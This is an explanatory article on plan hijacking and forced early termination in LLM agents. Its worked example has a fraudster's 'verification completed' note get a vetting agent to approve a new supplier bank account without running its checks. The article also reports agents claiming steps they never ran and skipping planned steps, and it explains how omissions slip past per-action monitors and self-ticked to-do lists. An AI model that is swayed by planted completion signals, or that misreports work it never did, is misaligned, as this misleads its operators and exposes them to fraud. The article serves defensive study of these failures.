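# Plan hijacking and forced early termination in LLM agents whose plans are unenforced text

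## How an LLM agent plans, acts and decides to stop

Many agents that run on large language models (LLMs) write a plan in ordinary language before they start work. In a plan hijacking attack, an attacker places text where the agent will read it, which may get the agent to abandon its plan. In forced early termination, one form of the attack, the agent treats its task as finished and answers before completing every step of the plan. The attack works through ordinary features of agents: where the plan is stored, what the model reads before each step, and which rule ends a run.

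### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as a web search, a database query or an email. Each available action is called a tool, and a request to use one is a tool call. The runtime is the ordinary software around the model that executes tool calls and keeps the logs.

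Each pass through the loop starts from the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next output. The context holds the operator's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the runtime executes the call, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, gives an example in which a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to fix the failing tests in one file. Claude first runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads two files, and in the third turn it edits the code and reruns the tests, which now pass. The fourth reply reports the fix in a sentence of text and contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

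The runtime contributes very little judgement to planning, acting or stopping. GitHub's *The agent loop*, a documentation page for the command-line version of the Copilot coding agent, describes the program as "purely mechanical". It executes what the model asked for, calls the model again, and lets the model decide when to stop. Every turn is exactly one call to the model, with no hidden calls for planning, evaluation or completion checking. Developers who want to check that the work was done have to add that check themselves.

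In Anthropic's SDK, the context also keeps growing across turns, so the contents of a file or web page end up in the same text as the operator's instructions. When the context is nearly full, the SDK replaces older messages with a summary. The summary should preserve key decisions, but Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A plan the model wrote in its first turn could presumably be lost the same way.

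### Choosing each step, or planning first

One of the most common agent designs goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step t the agent has the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each a is an action and each o is an observation returned by the world. The model picks its next action based on cₜ. *ReAct* adds a second kind of action, the thought, which is text the model writes for its own later use. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the context, giving cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought).

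Yao and colleagues count plans as thoughts in this sense, along with notes on progress and on how to handle exceptions. A ReAct agent's plan is therefore part of the text the model reads before it picks an action. Finishing, however, is itself an action. In the question-answering experiments, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a string on a page, or issue a finish command with its answer, which closed the task. Agents today have an equivalent, the final-answer call, which ends the run and returns a result.

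The main alternative to ReAct is plan-then-execute. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes it as a split between a planner, usually a strong model, which writes the whole plan first, and an executor, which carries it out step by step. A ReAct agent can adapt at once to a surprising result, but it needs a model call for every action and plans only one step ahead. Plan-then-execute does the most computationally demanding reasoning at the start and makes the run predictable. Its weakness is that the executor will follow a bad plan unless the designer has allowed for replanning, which replaces the remaining steps during the run. Some systems add a verifier, either a person or a program, that inspects the plan before execution begins. The verifier checks only the plan and can't see whether the steps are later carried out.

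*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the strict version of the pattern. In its example, a user wants today's schedule sent to his boss. Before the agent opens the calendar, it fixes two tool calls, one to read today's entries and then one to write an email to the boss's address. The security case for the pattern is that hostile text in a calendar entry cannot add a third call, though it can still corrupt the body of the email.

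Many systems that plan first are less strict. The executor can be a few lines of code that map each step to a function, but Del Rosario and colleagues note that it can also be a complete ReAct agent, in which case the model again chooses actions from everything in its context. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) classify agents by what controls the order of events. Their "flat ReAct" agent declares no plan. Their "Plan+ReAct" agent writes a plan and passes it as text to a generic ReAct executor; they call this plan "declared but unenforced". In their third design, the model declares a type of plan, and ordinary code hands the task to an executor whose program has that structure, such as one that follows a fixed list without replanning or one that revises the remaining steps after each result. Plan hijacking is mainly a problem for Plan+ReAct,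 where people may rely on the plan but no code makes the agent follow it.

### Several agents in a pipeline

Larger systems divide the work among several agents, each with its own instructions. An orchestrator receives the task and routes it, a planner breaks it into sub-tasks, researchers retrieve information, and a reviewer examines what the others produced. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a ten-agent test system of this kind: an orchestrator, a planner, two researchers, an analyst, a coder, a reviewer that compares the work with the plan, a critic that examines consistency and confidence, a summarizer and a final validator.

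The agents communicate by messages, and each agent's output becomes part of the next one's context. The orchestrator therefore often has only another agent's report as evidence that a step is complete. Adding a reviewer does not necessarily solve this problem, because the reviewer in such a pipeline is also a language model reading text that other agents wrote. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a looser arrangement, the handoff, in which one agent passes the whole run to a specialist and the same loop continues with the specialist's model.

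### Three ways a run ends

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the stopping rules of existing agents into three kinds. The simplest is self-evaluation, in which the run stops when the model judges the task complete. The paper gives AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, as an example.

Under the second rule, the runtime decides when to stop based on the form of the model's output. In Anthropic's SDK and in OpenAI's, a reply without a tool call ends the run. In Hugging Face's smolagents framework, the model has to call a dedicated final-answer tool, and the CAMEL framework searches the model's text for a fixed phrase. None of these tests checks the work itself. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, read the source code of OpenHands, an open coding agent, and found that a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines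 as having completed the task. An agent that sends such a reply halfway through a task is therefore marked as successful, even though the program has a separate status for a stuck agent and uses it elsewhere.

The third kind is an outside check, such as unit tests, a comparison with a known answer or a person's approval. Xu and colleagues consider it more robust but limited to tasks with objectively verifiable results.

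Self-evaluation and checking the reply for a tool call both depend on text the agent has read. In self-evaluation, the model judges whether it is finished from a context that includes emails, web pages and tool results. The model also uses this context to decide whether to make a tool call. Xu and colleagues, who study how planted text can keep an agent running too long, say that the vast majority of production systems stop by one of these two rules, but they give no count.

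Wang and colleagues examined how runs end in seventeen widely used frameworks. In thirteen, the model generates the signal that ends a run. In three, the framework's own code computes it. The documentation for the last, CrewAI, was unclear. They chose the frameworks to cover the field, not at random, so the proportion does not estimate how common the practice is. Even when code computes the signal, it may not check the work. For one of the three, Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, their records list only a cap on iterations, five by default. Such caps are widespread, but they only limit how long an agent runs and do not prevent it from stopping too early. Anthropic's SDK returns an error result when a run exceeds its limit on turns or spending, and OpenAI's raises an exception when a run exceeds its turn limit.

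GitHub's Copilot has a safeguard against stopping early that doesn't use an outside test of whether the task is complete. The program emits one event whenever the loop ends and a different one when the model marks the task as complete. In autopilot mode, where no person is watching, if the loop ends without the second event, the program automatically sends a message telling the model to continue and not to declare completion while steps remain. This probably prevents some careless stops, but the safeguard is itself text in the context, and the model satisfies it by declaring the task complete.

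How independent an outside test is depends on its inputs. A sentence in an email cannot change the result of a test that checks logs kept by the runtime, but a test that has a second model read the same conversation is much closer to self-evaluation. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, lists a critic model's approval, an approved checklist and the bare word "done" among the signals that are easy to produce and weakly grounded. In Liu's design, the agent proposes to stop and attaches its evidence, a deterministic program compares that evidence with the recorded tool results, and the agent goes back to work if the comparison fails.

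*An LLM-Orchestrated Agent for Directional-Coupler Design with Self-Consistent Eigenmode and FDTD Validation* (2026) describes the same division in an agent that designs an optical component by repeated simulation. The model can end the search by proposing that no further variant is worth trying, but only code can certify that the design has converged. The search may therefore stop too early, but the model cannot certify a poor design as finished.

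A test the agent devises itself lacks this independence. In *DeployBench* (2026), a benchmark where agents have to get published research software running, 181 runs failed, and in 102 of them the agent had chosen to stop. GPT-5.3-Codex ended twelve of these runs, and it had run a meaningful check before finishing each one. Across models, the agents that ran such checks had tested the wrong target, used an easier test than the benchmark's, or missed a requirement of the task.

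### Indirect prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text into the material a model processes to make the model depart from what its operator intended. The injection is direct if the attacker is the user typing the request. It is indirect if the attacker plants the text in third-party content, such as a web page, a PDF, an email or the response of an online service, that an agent reads while working for someone else. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the operator's instructions; as Bappy and colleagues point out, control of a single resource that the agent will fetch is enough. Instructions and retrieved data reach the model as one body of text, and the pipelines that Bappy and colleagues describe do not give them separate types that would stop the model from treating data as an instruction. The planted text can be a command, such as to leak a file or send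 money, or a false statement of fact that would change what the agent does if it accepted the statement as true.

### A supplier changes its bank account

Suppose a company uses an agent to vet changes to its supplier records. An email arrives in a supplier's name, asking the company to send future payments to a new bank account. The agent has to decide whether the request is genuine, and it writes a plan:

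1. Read the request.
2. Fetch the supplier record.
3. Fetch recent invoices.
4. Check the account name with the bank register.
5. Confirm through the contact on file.
6. Answer.

Step 5 must follow step 2 because it uses the contact details found there, whereas a fraudster would put his own telephone number in the email. Only steps 2 to 5 could expose a forgery, because they draw on sources other than the request.

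The email also contains a note that verification has been completed. The note includes no command, and an honest supplier might write something similar. The agent has to read it because step 1 is to read the request. After that step, the context holds the instructions, the six-step plan and the note, and the runtime calls the model for its next output.

If the model requests the supplier record, the plan continues. If it writes an approval instead, a runtime that stops at the first reply without a tool call will end the run and return the approval as the result. The log will show step 1 followed directly by step 6, and the run will be nowhere near any turn limit. A plain-code executor would have fetched the supplier record whatever the note contained. An outside test that searched the log for the register check and the call to the supplier's contact would have found neither and rejected the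 answer.

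## What counts as plan hijacking and forced early termination

In the supplier example, an agent that approves the new bank account right after reading the email has skipped every check on its list. Agents sometimes have good reasons to skip steps, so an unfinished plan does not prove that anyone hijacked the run. A definition has to state how closely an agent must follow its plan and when planted text is to blame for a departure from it.

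### The binding condition and the delegation boundary

Bappy and colleagues give the simplest formulation. A planner declares a sequence of k sub-tasks, π = ⟨s₁, …, sₖ⟩, and π̂ is the sequence that the agents actually carry out. The plan is binding if π̂ = π and some mechanism rejects any trace that departs from it. In forced early termination, a planted signal cuts the trace off at some step j before the last one:

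π̂ = ⟨s₁, …, sⱼ⟩, with j < k.

The agent makes its final-answer call at that point and treats the other k − j steps as already done.

Suppose the agent reads the supplier's email, fetches the supplier record and then approves the change without looking at the invoices, querying the bank register or calling the contact on file. Here k = 6 and j = 2. The formula doesn't quite fit, because step 6 of this plan is the answer, and the agent did answer. The runtime's log is therefore ⟨s₁, s₂, s₆⟩, which skips steps 3 to 5 instead of stopping after step 2. The logged steps form a prefix of the plan only if the final-answer call is left out of both sequences.

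Bappy and colleagues use the term "delegation boundary" for the line between a declared plan and its enforcement. In a pipeline, this boundary is where the planner hands sub-tasks to the agents that execute them. In the frameworks they describe, the orchestrator accepts the planner's report that the work is complete, so a compromised planner can end a run before any researcher or reviewer agent has started.

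A completion signal in an email first crosses what the paper calls the content boundary, between retrieved data and the operator's instructions. It then takes effect at the delegation boundary, where no mechanism compares the claim with the plan. This makes the attack hard to classify, and the paper's own categories overlap. It lists false completion signals under both prompt injection, which succeeds if the payload passes through at least two agents without being flagged, and plan hijacking, which arrives through the planner and succeeds if plan compliance falls below 0.5. In one of the paper's example runs, an orchestrator planned four retrieval steps and answered at step 2 without executing any of them. The paper lists this run under consensus poisoning, where an orchestrator accepts one agent's claim without a second source, but early termination describes it at least as well.

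### Four runs that strict equality misjudges

If the supplier record fetched in step 2 shows that the company blocked this supplier for fraud last month, the agent rejects the request at once. One serious problem is enough for a rejection, so the invoices, the register and the telephone call could no longer change the answer. The trace is ⟨s₁, s₂, s₆⟩, the same as in the hijacked run, but that run ended in an approval, which depends on every check.

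Replanning also makes the trace differ from π. If the bank register is down, the agent might ask the bank for written confirmation instead, which adds a step that π lacks. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent and found that, with some models, the agent overrode the instructed plan depending on how the run was going and how hard the problem was. Compliance was higher overall in the runs that fixed the bug, so not every departure is an improvement.

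When a step runs but fails, comparing the trace with π can be wrong in both directions. If the register query times out and the agent repeats it, the trace contains s₄ twice and no longer equals π. If the agent ignores the timeout and carries on, the trace equals π even though nobody has checked the account name. A failed step can also lead the agent to finish early. In one run that Bappy and colleagues describe, the agent's first search failed, and it concluded that the compound was diamond without retrieving anything. The log has no record of steps 2 to 6 of its plan.

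In the last case, the agent claims to have taken a step that it never ran. For example, it may write that the register confirmed the account name when it never queried the register. Bappy and colleagues found a run whose output credited its conclusion to an internal investigation by the search agent, although the log contained no call to that agent. If π̂ comes from the agent's own account, equality holds even when a step never ran, so π̂ has to come from the runtime.

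### Required steps, their order and the right to revise

A weaker condition allows retries and detours. Oota and colleagues check their Plan+ReAct runs with a program that removes any plan text that doesn't name an action, then looks for an action matching each remaining step. The matches must come in the declared order, but other actions may come between them, so π must be a subsequence of π̂. An agent that rejects a blocked supplier after step 2 still fails this condition. The condition also requires the invoice step to come before the register check, although neither depends on the other.

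Liu and colleagues use a graded measure instead. They divide a bug fix into phases and compute three scores:

- phase compliance, the share of planned phases that appear in the trace;
- order compliance, the share of planned phases whose first appearances are in the right relative order;
- phase fidelity, the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases that are in the plan, the trace or both.

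Overall compliance is the cube root of their product. In the supplier example, if each step counts as a phase, the hijacked run scores (3/6 × 3/6 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63. A run that skipped only the call to the supplier's contact would score about 0.89, even though that call might have been the one check that exposed the fraud.

A threshold on such a score has the same problem. Bappy and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 but give no formula for plan compliance. If plan compliance means the share of planned steps that ran, the hijacked supplier run scores 2/5 when the final answer isn't counted as a step and 3/6 when it is. The attack would succeed under the first count but fail under the second.

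A condition for security should instead name the steps on which each answer depends. Write R(a) for the steps required before the agent may give answer a, and u ≺ v if step v needs the result of step u. The agent may then give answer a if:

1. for every step in R(a), the runtime's log contains an action that carried it out and returned a usable result;
2. whenever u ≺ v and both steps are required, the successful action for u came before the one for v;
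3. nobody has changed R or the ordering during the run without the authority to do so.

For an approval, R contains steps 1 to 5. For a rejection, it contains step 1 and whichever check found the problem. Under this condition, the agent may reject a blocked supplier early, retry a failed query or check the register before the invoices. A timeout doesn't count as a check, and neither does a claim with no matching entry in the log. The agent can meet the condition and still give a wrong answer, because it can misread the results.

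The third clause is the hardest to get right. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, allows for replanning. In one example, it faults a search agent for moving to the final answer without doing the investigation steps in its most recent plan. Judging an agent against its most recent plan is fair if the agent replans for legitimate reasons, but an attacker could exploit this standard by planting a note that gets the agent to remove every step except the answer. The agent would then follow its most recent plan perfectly. A model that has just read the attacker's text therefore shouldn't have the authority to remove a required step. That authority could belong to the user, a fixed rule in code or a planner that has never seen the email.

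*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) assumes the strict form of plan-then-execute, in which a trusted interpreter runs the plan so that the model cannot skip or alter a step.

Someone also has to write R. A company can do this for a vetting procedure it already follows. For an open research question, nobody may know in advance which searches the answer will need, and deciding which steps are required is then a matter of judgement.

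### Neighbouring attacks and an ordinary failure

A run that breaks this condition has ended too early, but it counts as forced early termination only if planted text caused it to end. Several other attacks also change what an agent does with its plan.

In plan injection, the attacker adds malicious steps to the plan itself. *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar et al., 2025) demonstrates this on Agent-E, a web agent with separate planning and browsing components. The attacker could alter the agent's stored context but not the web pages it visited. In one example, the user wants a recipe, and the inserted steps have the agent look for nearby restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to find the closest one, and send that address to the attacker's site. Safety rules in the prompt and markers around retrieved content greatly reduced attacks through web pages, but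 chains of plausible steps like those in the recipe example still succeeded 46% of the time against Agent-E.

Under plan injection, the agent follows its altered stored plan, so comparing the trace with that plan shows no mismatch. The runtime can detect the change only if it has kept a copy of the original plan. Forced early termination leaves the plan intact but shortens the trace, so comparing the two would reveal the missing steps.

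Goal hijacking replaces the user's task with another. The supplier's email might get the agent to collect every other supplier's bank details instead of vetting the request. The agent skips the planned checks here too, but it takes new actions in their place, and these appear in the log. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) attributes the surveyed attacks on the tool layer to "principal trust inversion", in which agents treat text from their environment as authoritative, although the developer, the operator and the user should all outrank it. A false completion signal depends on the same mistake.

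An attacker can also corrupt a fact without changing the plan's steps. In an example from *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a summary of an invoice, and a planted instruction makes the agent report a total of $50 instead of $500. The agent still carries out every planned action. The success rate of such attacks seems to depend on the type of claim. When Patlan and colleagues inserted false answers into Agent-E's plans, worded to fit the user's task, the attack succeeded in 18.7% of runs on factual questions and 94.7% on questions of opinion, possibly because the model could contradict the false facts from its own knowledge. The model has no such knowledge of whether someone has already verified a particular supplier, so it may be less likely to reject a false completion signal.

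Some attackers, like those Xu and colleagues study, want the agent to run longer. In *Convergent Detour Hijacking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) publish a malicious skill. A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads when it seems relevant. The malicious one leads the agent through other skills it doesn't need and then back to its task. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, runs that loaded the malicious skill and still completed the task used 67% more tokens and took 92% longer.

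The definition of the attack compares runs with and without the malicious skill. Both runs must complete the task, and the attacked run must use every skill from the clean run plus at least one unnecessary one, so the definition doesn't require a single correct plan. A similar comparison would work for forced early termination. It would run the same task with and without the planted text and check whether the required steps disappear. Because a model's behaviour varies between runs, a single pair would prove little, and the comparison should use rates over many runs.

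The comparison is necessary because agents also stop early when there is no attacker. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling exceptions in agent workflows, lists this failure as "Stopping Too Early". The agent treats a partial success or a shallow check as completion and ends the task before executing all the logically required steps, with no explicit failure. In the paper's example, a multi-agent system produces a design and halts, so the agents responsible for building and validating it never start. The log of such a run can be identical to that of a hijacked run. Even a completion signal in the context is weak evidence of an attack, since the agent might have stopped without it. The diamond run was also an ordinary failure. Bappy and colleagues took their attack classes from failures in runs without an attacker, assuming that an adversary could trigger them deliberately.

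### Harm by omission

In the hijacked supplier run, the agent read an email it was supposed to read, fetched a record it was allowed to fetch, and gave an answer it was authorised to give. A runtime monitor that judges each action separately would allow all three. If such a monitor accepts every action in a complete run, it will also accept the same run with any of those actions removed. Detecting an omission requires an outside check of the whole log before the final answer takes effect.

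Dongol's formal definition of security does not cover omitted steps. It compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but uses a model that never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if its only leaks are ones the reference agent also has. An injection succeeds if it produces a call outside the plan or corrupts a value the plan uses, so making the agent skip a step does not count. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call passes the test trivially, so task completion needs a separate check. The proofs do not cover hijacking that leaks nothing.

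Labelled data can also miss steps that the agent skipped. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of hijacked agent runs, gives each executed step one of four labels. In its fully hijacked runs, one to three benign steps come before the injection, and every step after it is labelled hijacked. In the supplier run, an annotator could label the premature approval as hijacked, but couldn't label the three missing checks because the agent never executed them.

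Bappy and colleagues analysed 147 runs from the TRAIL benchmark. All of them had a perfect security score under TRAIL's rubric, including those in which agents abandoned their plans. The scores aren't clearly wrong, because no attacker was involved, but an operator could not use such a score to find out whether an agent had carried out its checks.

### Preserved and disrupted tasks

Chang and colleagues classify prompt injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories. They classify the planted instruction together with the user's task and the system that processes it, because the same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate request in another. The table applies their scheme to the case where a fraudster wrote the supplier's note.

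| Dimension | Categories | The supplier's note |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | untrusted or trusted source | untrusted: an outside email |
| Fragmentation | one payload or several | one payload |
| Presentation visibility | visible to the user or hidden | visible |
| Instruction interpretability | directly readable or needs decoding | directly readable |
| Conditionality | unconditional or conditional | unconditional |
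| Agent state modification | leaves lasting state alone or changes it | leaves it alone |
| Topic relation | off-topic or on-topic | on-topic |
| Intended effect | changes the choice of actions or only their content | changes the choice of actions |
| Original-task completion | disrupts or preserves the user's task | disrupts |

The last three labels need some interpretation, because the scheme describes a planted instruction and the note contains none. To apply them, one has to read the note as a request to skip the checks. The labels for intended effect and task completion record what the attacker wants, so the note still counts as task-disrupting even if the agent ignores it and completes every step.

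Whether an early finish disrupts the task depends on what the user asked for. The company asked for vetting, so an approval without checks leaves the task undone even if the supplier turns out to be genuine. By contrast, Chang and colleagues give an example of a task-preserving attack in which an agent sends a report to the user's supervisor, as requested, and also to the attacker. The extra recipient appears in the log. In the supplier case, the user may not notice that the task was disrupted, because he receives an approval, as he would if the agent had done the work.

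The scheme has a limitation for studying forced early termination because its category for changes to the choice of actions groups removing actions with adding, replacing and reordering them. A benchmark can therefore cover this category with only unauthorised payments and never test an attack that removes a step. None of the six publicly documented attacks that Chang and colleagues analyse works mainly by dropping steps. The harm in those attacks comes from leaked data, an injected command or a malicious entry in the agent's memory.

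They also used the scheme to generate new tests from 40 cases in AgentDojo, a widely used prompt injection benchmark. Against an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna without added defences, none of the original attacks succeeded, but 17.5% of the new versions did. The new attacks were all on-topic, conditional and limited to changing content, so the experiment cannot show which of these properties made them more successful. It also did not test attacks that make an agent drop steps. A perfect result on the original cases is therefore poor evidence of resistance to attacks, such as completion signals, that stay on the subject of the user's task.

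## Why a plan written as text does not bind the agent

A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every token it knows, given the context, and the software that runs the model draws one. If a reply a consists of the tokens w₁, …, wₙ and c is the context, then

P(a | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

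The declared plan enters this formula only as part of c. Once the supplier agent has read the email, the plan should make a request for the supplier record more likely and an immediate approval less likely. The approval still has some probability, because the function that converts the model's scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before drawing one, so in some contexts an approval can't occur. But the email is part of the context, so it can affect which tokens are discarded.

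*From Plan to Action*, a study of coding agents by Liu and colleagues, calls a plan written as text "advisory and without enforcement". Its influence depends on how the model reads it, what the model learned in training and what else is in the context.

### No type or role for plans

Ordinary software can keep a database query separate from the data a user types into it. Language models have a weaker substitute, role tags, which label each stretch of the context as system instructions, a user's message, the model's reasoning, its reply or the output of a tool. Developers train models to give system instructions the most authority and to use tool output as information without obeying it. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as everything else, so the separation holds only as far as the model has learned to maintain it.

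Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models distinguish roles by their tags. They wrapped the same web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the text was identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, processed by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The classifier assigned passages written in the style of the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. This average was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags, so the model was evidently recognising the speaker by style. In three models, text that sounded like a user but was inside tool tags had a 79–88% probability of being classified as the user's.

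This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues reworded planted text to keep its argument but remove the style of the role it imitated, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This drop makes a causal link between confusion and attack success more plausible than the correlation alone would. None of these attacks tried to make an agent finish early, so the percentages don't apply to completion signals.

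None of the five roles is for plans, and frameworks differ in where they put them. SWE-agent, the coding agent that Liu and colleagues studied, has its plan in the system instructions. smolagents, the framework documented in Hugging Face's *Agents*, turns the agent's memory into a series of messages to the model. It presents the plan as a message from the model and adds a user message that says "Now proceed and carry out this plan." LangChain, another agent framework, provides a planning tool that returns the plan to the model as a tool result, according to the copy of its code in Supermodel Tools' *TodoListMiddleware Class*. Pydantic's Python toolkit for agents sometimes sends the plan as a user message, with a note that the agent, not the user, wrote it.

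The same six steps could therefore have the authority of the operator's instructions in one framework and of a fetched document in another. If the supplier agent fetches the email through a tool and keeps its plan in LangChain's planning tool, the email and the returned plan are both labeled as tool results. Better role recognition would not solve this problem, because the model is supposed to use information from tool results, and a note that someone has completed the verification appears to be information.

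### Who ticks the list

Many frameworks turn the plan into a to-do list and have the agent update each item's status as it works. Whether the list constrains the agent depends on what the software does with those statuses, even though such a list looks more like a control than a paragraph of text does.

LangChain's *TodoListMiddleware* gives the model a tool for writing a to-do list and instructions for using it. In the JavaScript version, each item has a description and a status of pending, in progress or completed. Under LangChain's default instructions, the model should mark an item completed as soon as it has done the step, and is encouraged to revise the list when new information makes old tasks irrelevant. When the model calls the tool, Supermodel Tools' copy of the code replaces the stored list with whatever the model sent and confirms the update, without checking the statuses against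 the tool calls the model has made.

LangChain does enforce one rule, that the model may update the list at most once per turn. Each update replaces the whole list, so if there were two in one turn, it would be unclear which one counts. The check, documented in LangChain's *after_model*, runs after each model reply and rejects any reply with more than one update. A final answer given while four items are still pending contains no update, so the check does not reject it.

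Suppose the supplier agent uses such a list. After reading the email, the model could send a new version of the list with steps 2 to 5 marked completed. The framework would store it and reply with a confirmation that repeats the list. The fraudster's claim would then appear in the agent's own records, and the model would read it there in later steps without seeing that it came from the email.

The wording of that confirmation can matter even without an attacker. In *fix(langchain): neutralize write_todos tool message*, LangChain contributor Nick Hollon (2026) proposed shortening it to a neutral acknowledgement. He explained that a list full of completed items was prompting some models, notably Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, to wrap up with an empty recap instead of the answer the user had asked for. This is a developer's diagnosis without measurements, but it concerns text that the framework itself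 had put in the context.

Other to-do tools also check the form of the list. Spring (2026) describes a Java version modelled on the one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It allows only one item in progress at a time, which makes the agent work through the steps in sequence. The model can still satisfy this rule by marking every item completed, whether or not it did the work. CloudWeGo's *Eino ADK*, the documentation for another framework, describes the list as a way to "inspire" the model's later reasoning. The model writes the list into the context, reads the first task from there, and updates the list afterwards.

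Pydantic offers optional dependencies between steps, which come closer to the ordering condition that a vetting plan needs. The software rejects circular dependencies and blocks a step until its prerequisite is resolved, but a cancelled prerequisite counts as resolved. In the supplier plan, the call to the contact on file depends on fetching the supplier record, so cancelling the fetch would unblock the call.

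Two frameworks can delay the end of a run. *Planning Mode*, from the vendor xpander.ai, retries until all tasks on the list are complete, up to a limit of three attempts. This should catch an agent that stops while tasks are still marked incomplete, but if the agent sets the statuses itself, it can also pass the check by marking unfinished tasks complete. Hugging Face's smolagents accepts optional functions that must approve the final answer. These functions receive the answer and the agent's memory, so a developer could write one that looks for the register query. The developer has to write this check because setting a planning interval only makes the agent plan again after a set number of steps.

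### Trained habits

Training gives a model its own ways of doing familiar tasks, and these may differ from the plan. Liu and colleagues separated the two influences by varying the plan while keeping the agent and the tasks the same. Their main experiments used 497 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, and four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases, in which the agent finds the relevant code, reproduces the bug with a new test, patches the code, and validates the patch with tests.

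In one setting, the researchers removed the plan. Devstral-small still went through most of the standard workflow, as did GPT-5 mini, though it often skipped reproducing the bug. The DeepSeek models mostly just found the code and patched it. High compliance with the standard plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan controls the agent, since some models would have taken many of the same steps without it.

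Tests in which the plan conflicts with an agent's habits are more informative. When Liu and colleagues told the agents to patch first and write the reproduction test afterwards, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. When they deleted the reproduction phase from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced the bug anyway, though less consistently than with no plan. The plan therefore affected how often the agents performed a step but did not control whether they performed it.

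A plan can affect an agent's results even when the agent follows it poorly. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan, and the drop was largest for DeepSeek-R1, which complied with the plan least. An incomplete plan generally hurt results more than having no plan. GPT-5 mini's results fell sharply when the researchers dropped validation from the plan, because the model normally uses that phase to find and correct bad patches before it submits them. DeepSeek-R1's results under altered plans are hard to interpret because it produced malformed tool calls in 349 runs when the researchers removed the reproduction phase, and in 413 when they only added a request for a summary at the end.

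Adding sensible steps to the plan didn't reliably help. Liu and colleagues added steps to run the project's existing tests at the start and end. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran such tests unprompted, and their success rates fell only slightly. DeepSeek-V3 did worse, possibly because the long test output distracted it from finding the bug. A model may be more inclined to skip a step from a company's own vetting procedure, such as telephoning a supplier's contact on file, because it has probably had less practice with that than with running tests.

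The standard plan also did harm in some cases. Each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs without the plan that it had failed to fix with it. When the researchers repeated the standard-plan runs to account for chance, between 4 and 16 of these bugs per model still went unfixed. In these cases, the plan had led the model to write an incorrect reproduction test, and the model then kept trying to pass that test without making progress. An agent that never departs from its plan would fail to fix such bugs every time.

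On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that is less likely to have been in the models' training data, compliance was 13% lower on average across 31 issues that at least one of the models could solve. The models may have partly memorised the usual workflow and followed it less on unfamiliar problems, but the greater difficulty could also explain the drop.

### Longer contexts and plan reminders

A plan's share of the context shrinks as the agent works. A 100-token plan makes up 5% of a 2,000-token context, but only 0.2% once the agent has fetched enough records and invoices to bring the context to 50,000 tokens. The model then has far more other text to take into account, though the plan's influence need not fall in proportion, because a model doesn't weigh text by length.

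Liu and colleagues suspected that this pressure was one reason agents deviated from their plans. To test this, they put the standard plan back into the context every five steps. Success rates rose for all four models. Compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three, so better plan-following can't fully explain the improvement. Even with the reminders, GPT-5 mini carried out an average of only 71% of the planned phases in the runs where it fixed the bug.

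The same data contain some evidence against dilution as the main cause. Devstral-small's runs contained 86 distinct actions on average, against 15 for DeepSeek-V3 and 14 for DeepSeek-R1, yet Devstral-small followed the planned phases in order most consistently. Across all runs, compliance had a very weak positive correlation with run size, whereas dilution would predict a negative one. Longer runs give an agent more chances to reach each phase at least once, which could hide some of dilution's effect. Padding the context with irrelevant text while keeping the task fixed would separate the two effects better.

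Reminders are more clearly useful when the framework shortens the context, because a plan removed from the context can no longer influence the model. Pydantic's toolkit restores the plan after shortening has removed the planning tools' results. During a run, it places the reminder after the latest tool results, so the reminder is among the last things the model reads.

The reminder's content matters as much as its placement. In the SWE-agent experiment, the researchers re-inserted the original plan, but a toolkit that re-inserts the stored plan will repeat whatever the model last wrote there. If the supplier's note has already led the model to cancel the register check, every reminder will repeat the cancellation. Re-inserting an original copy that the agent can't edit avoids this problem, but the reminder is still text, and the model can still answer early after reading it.

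### When agents write their own plans

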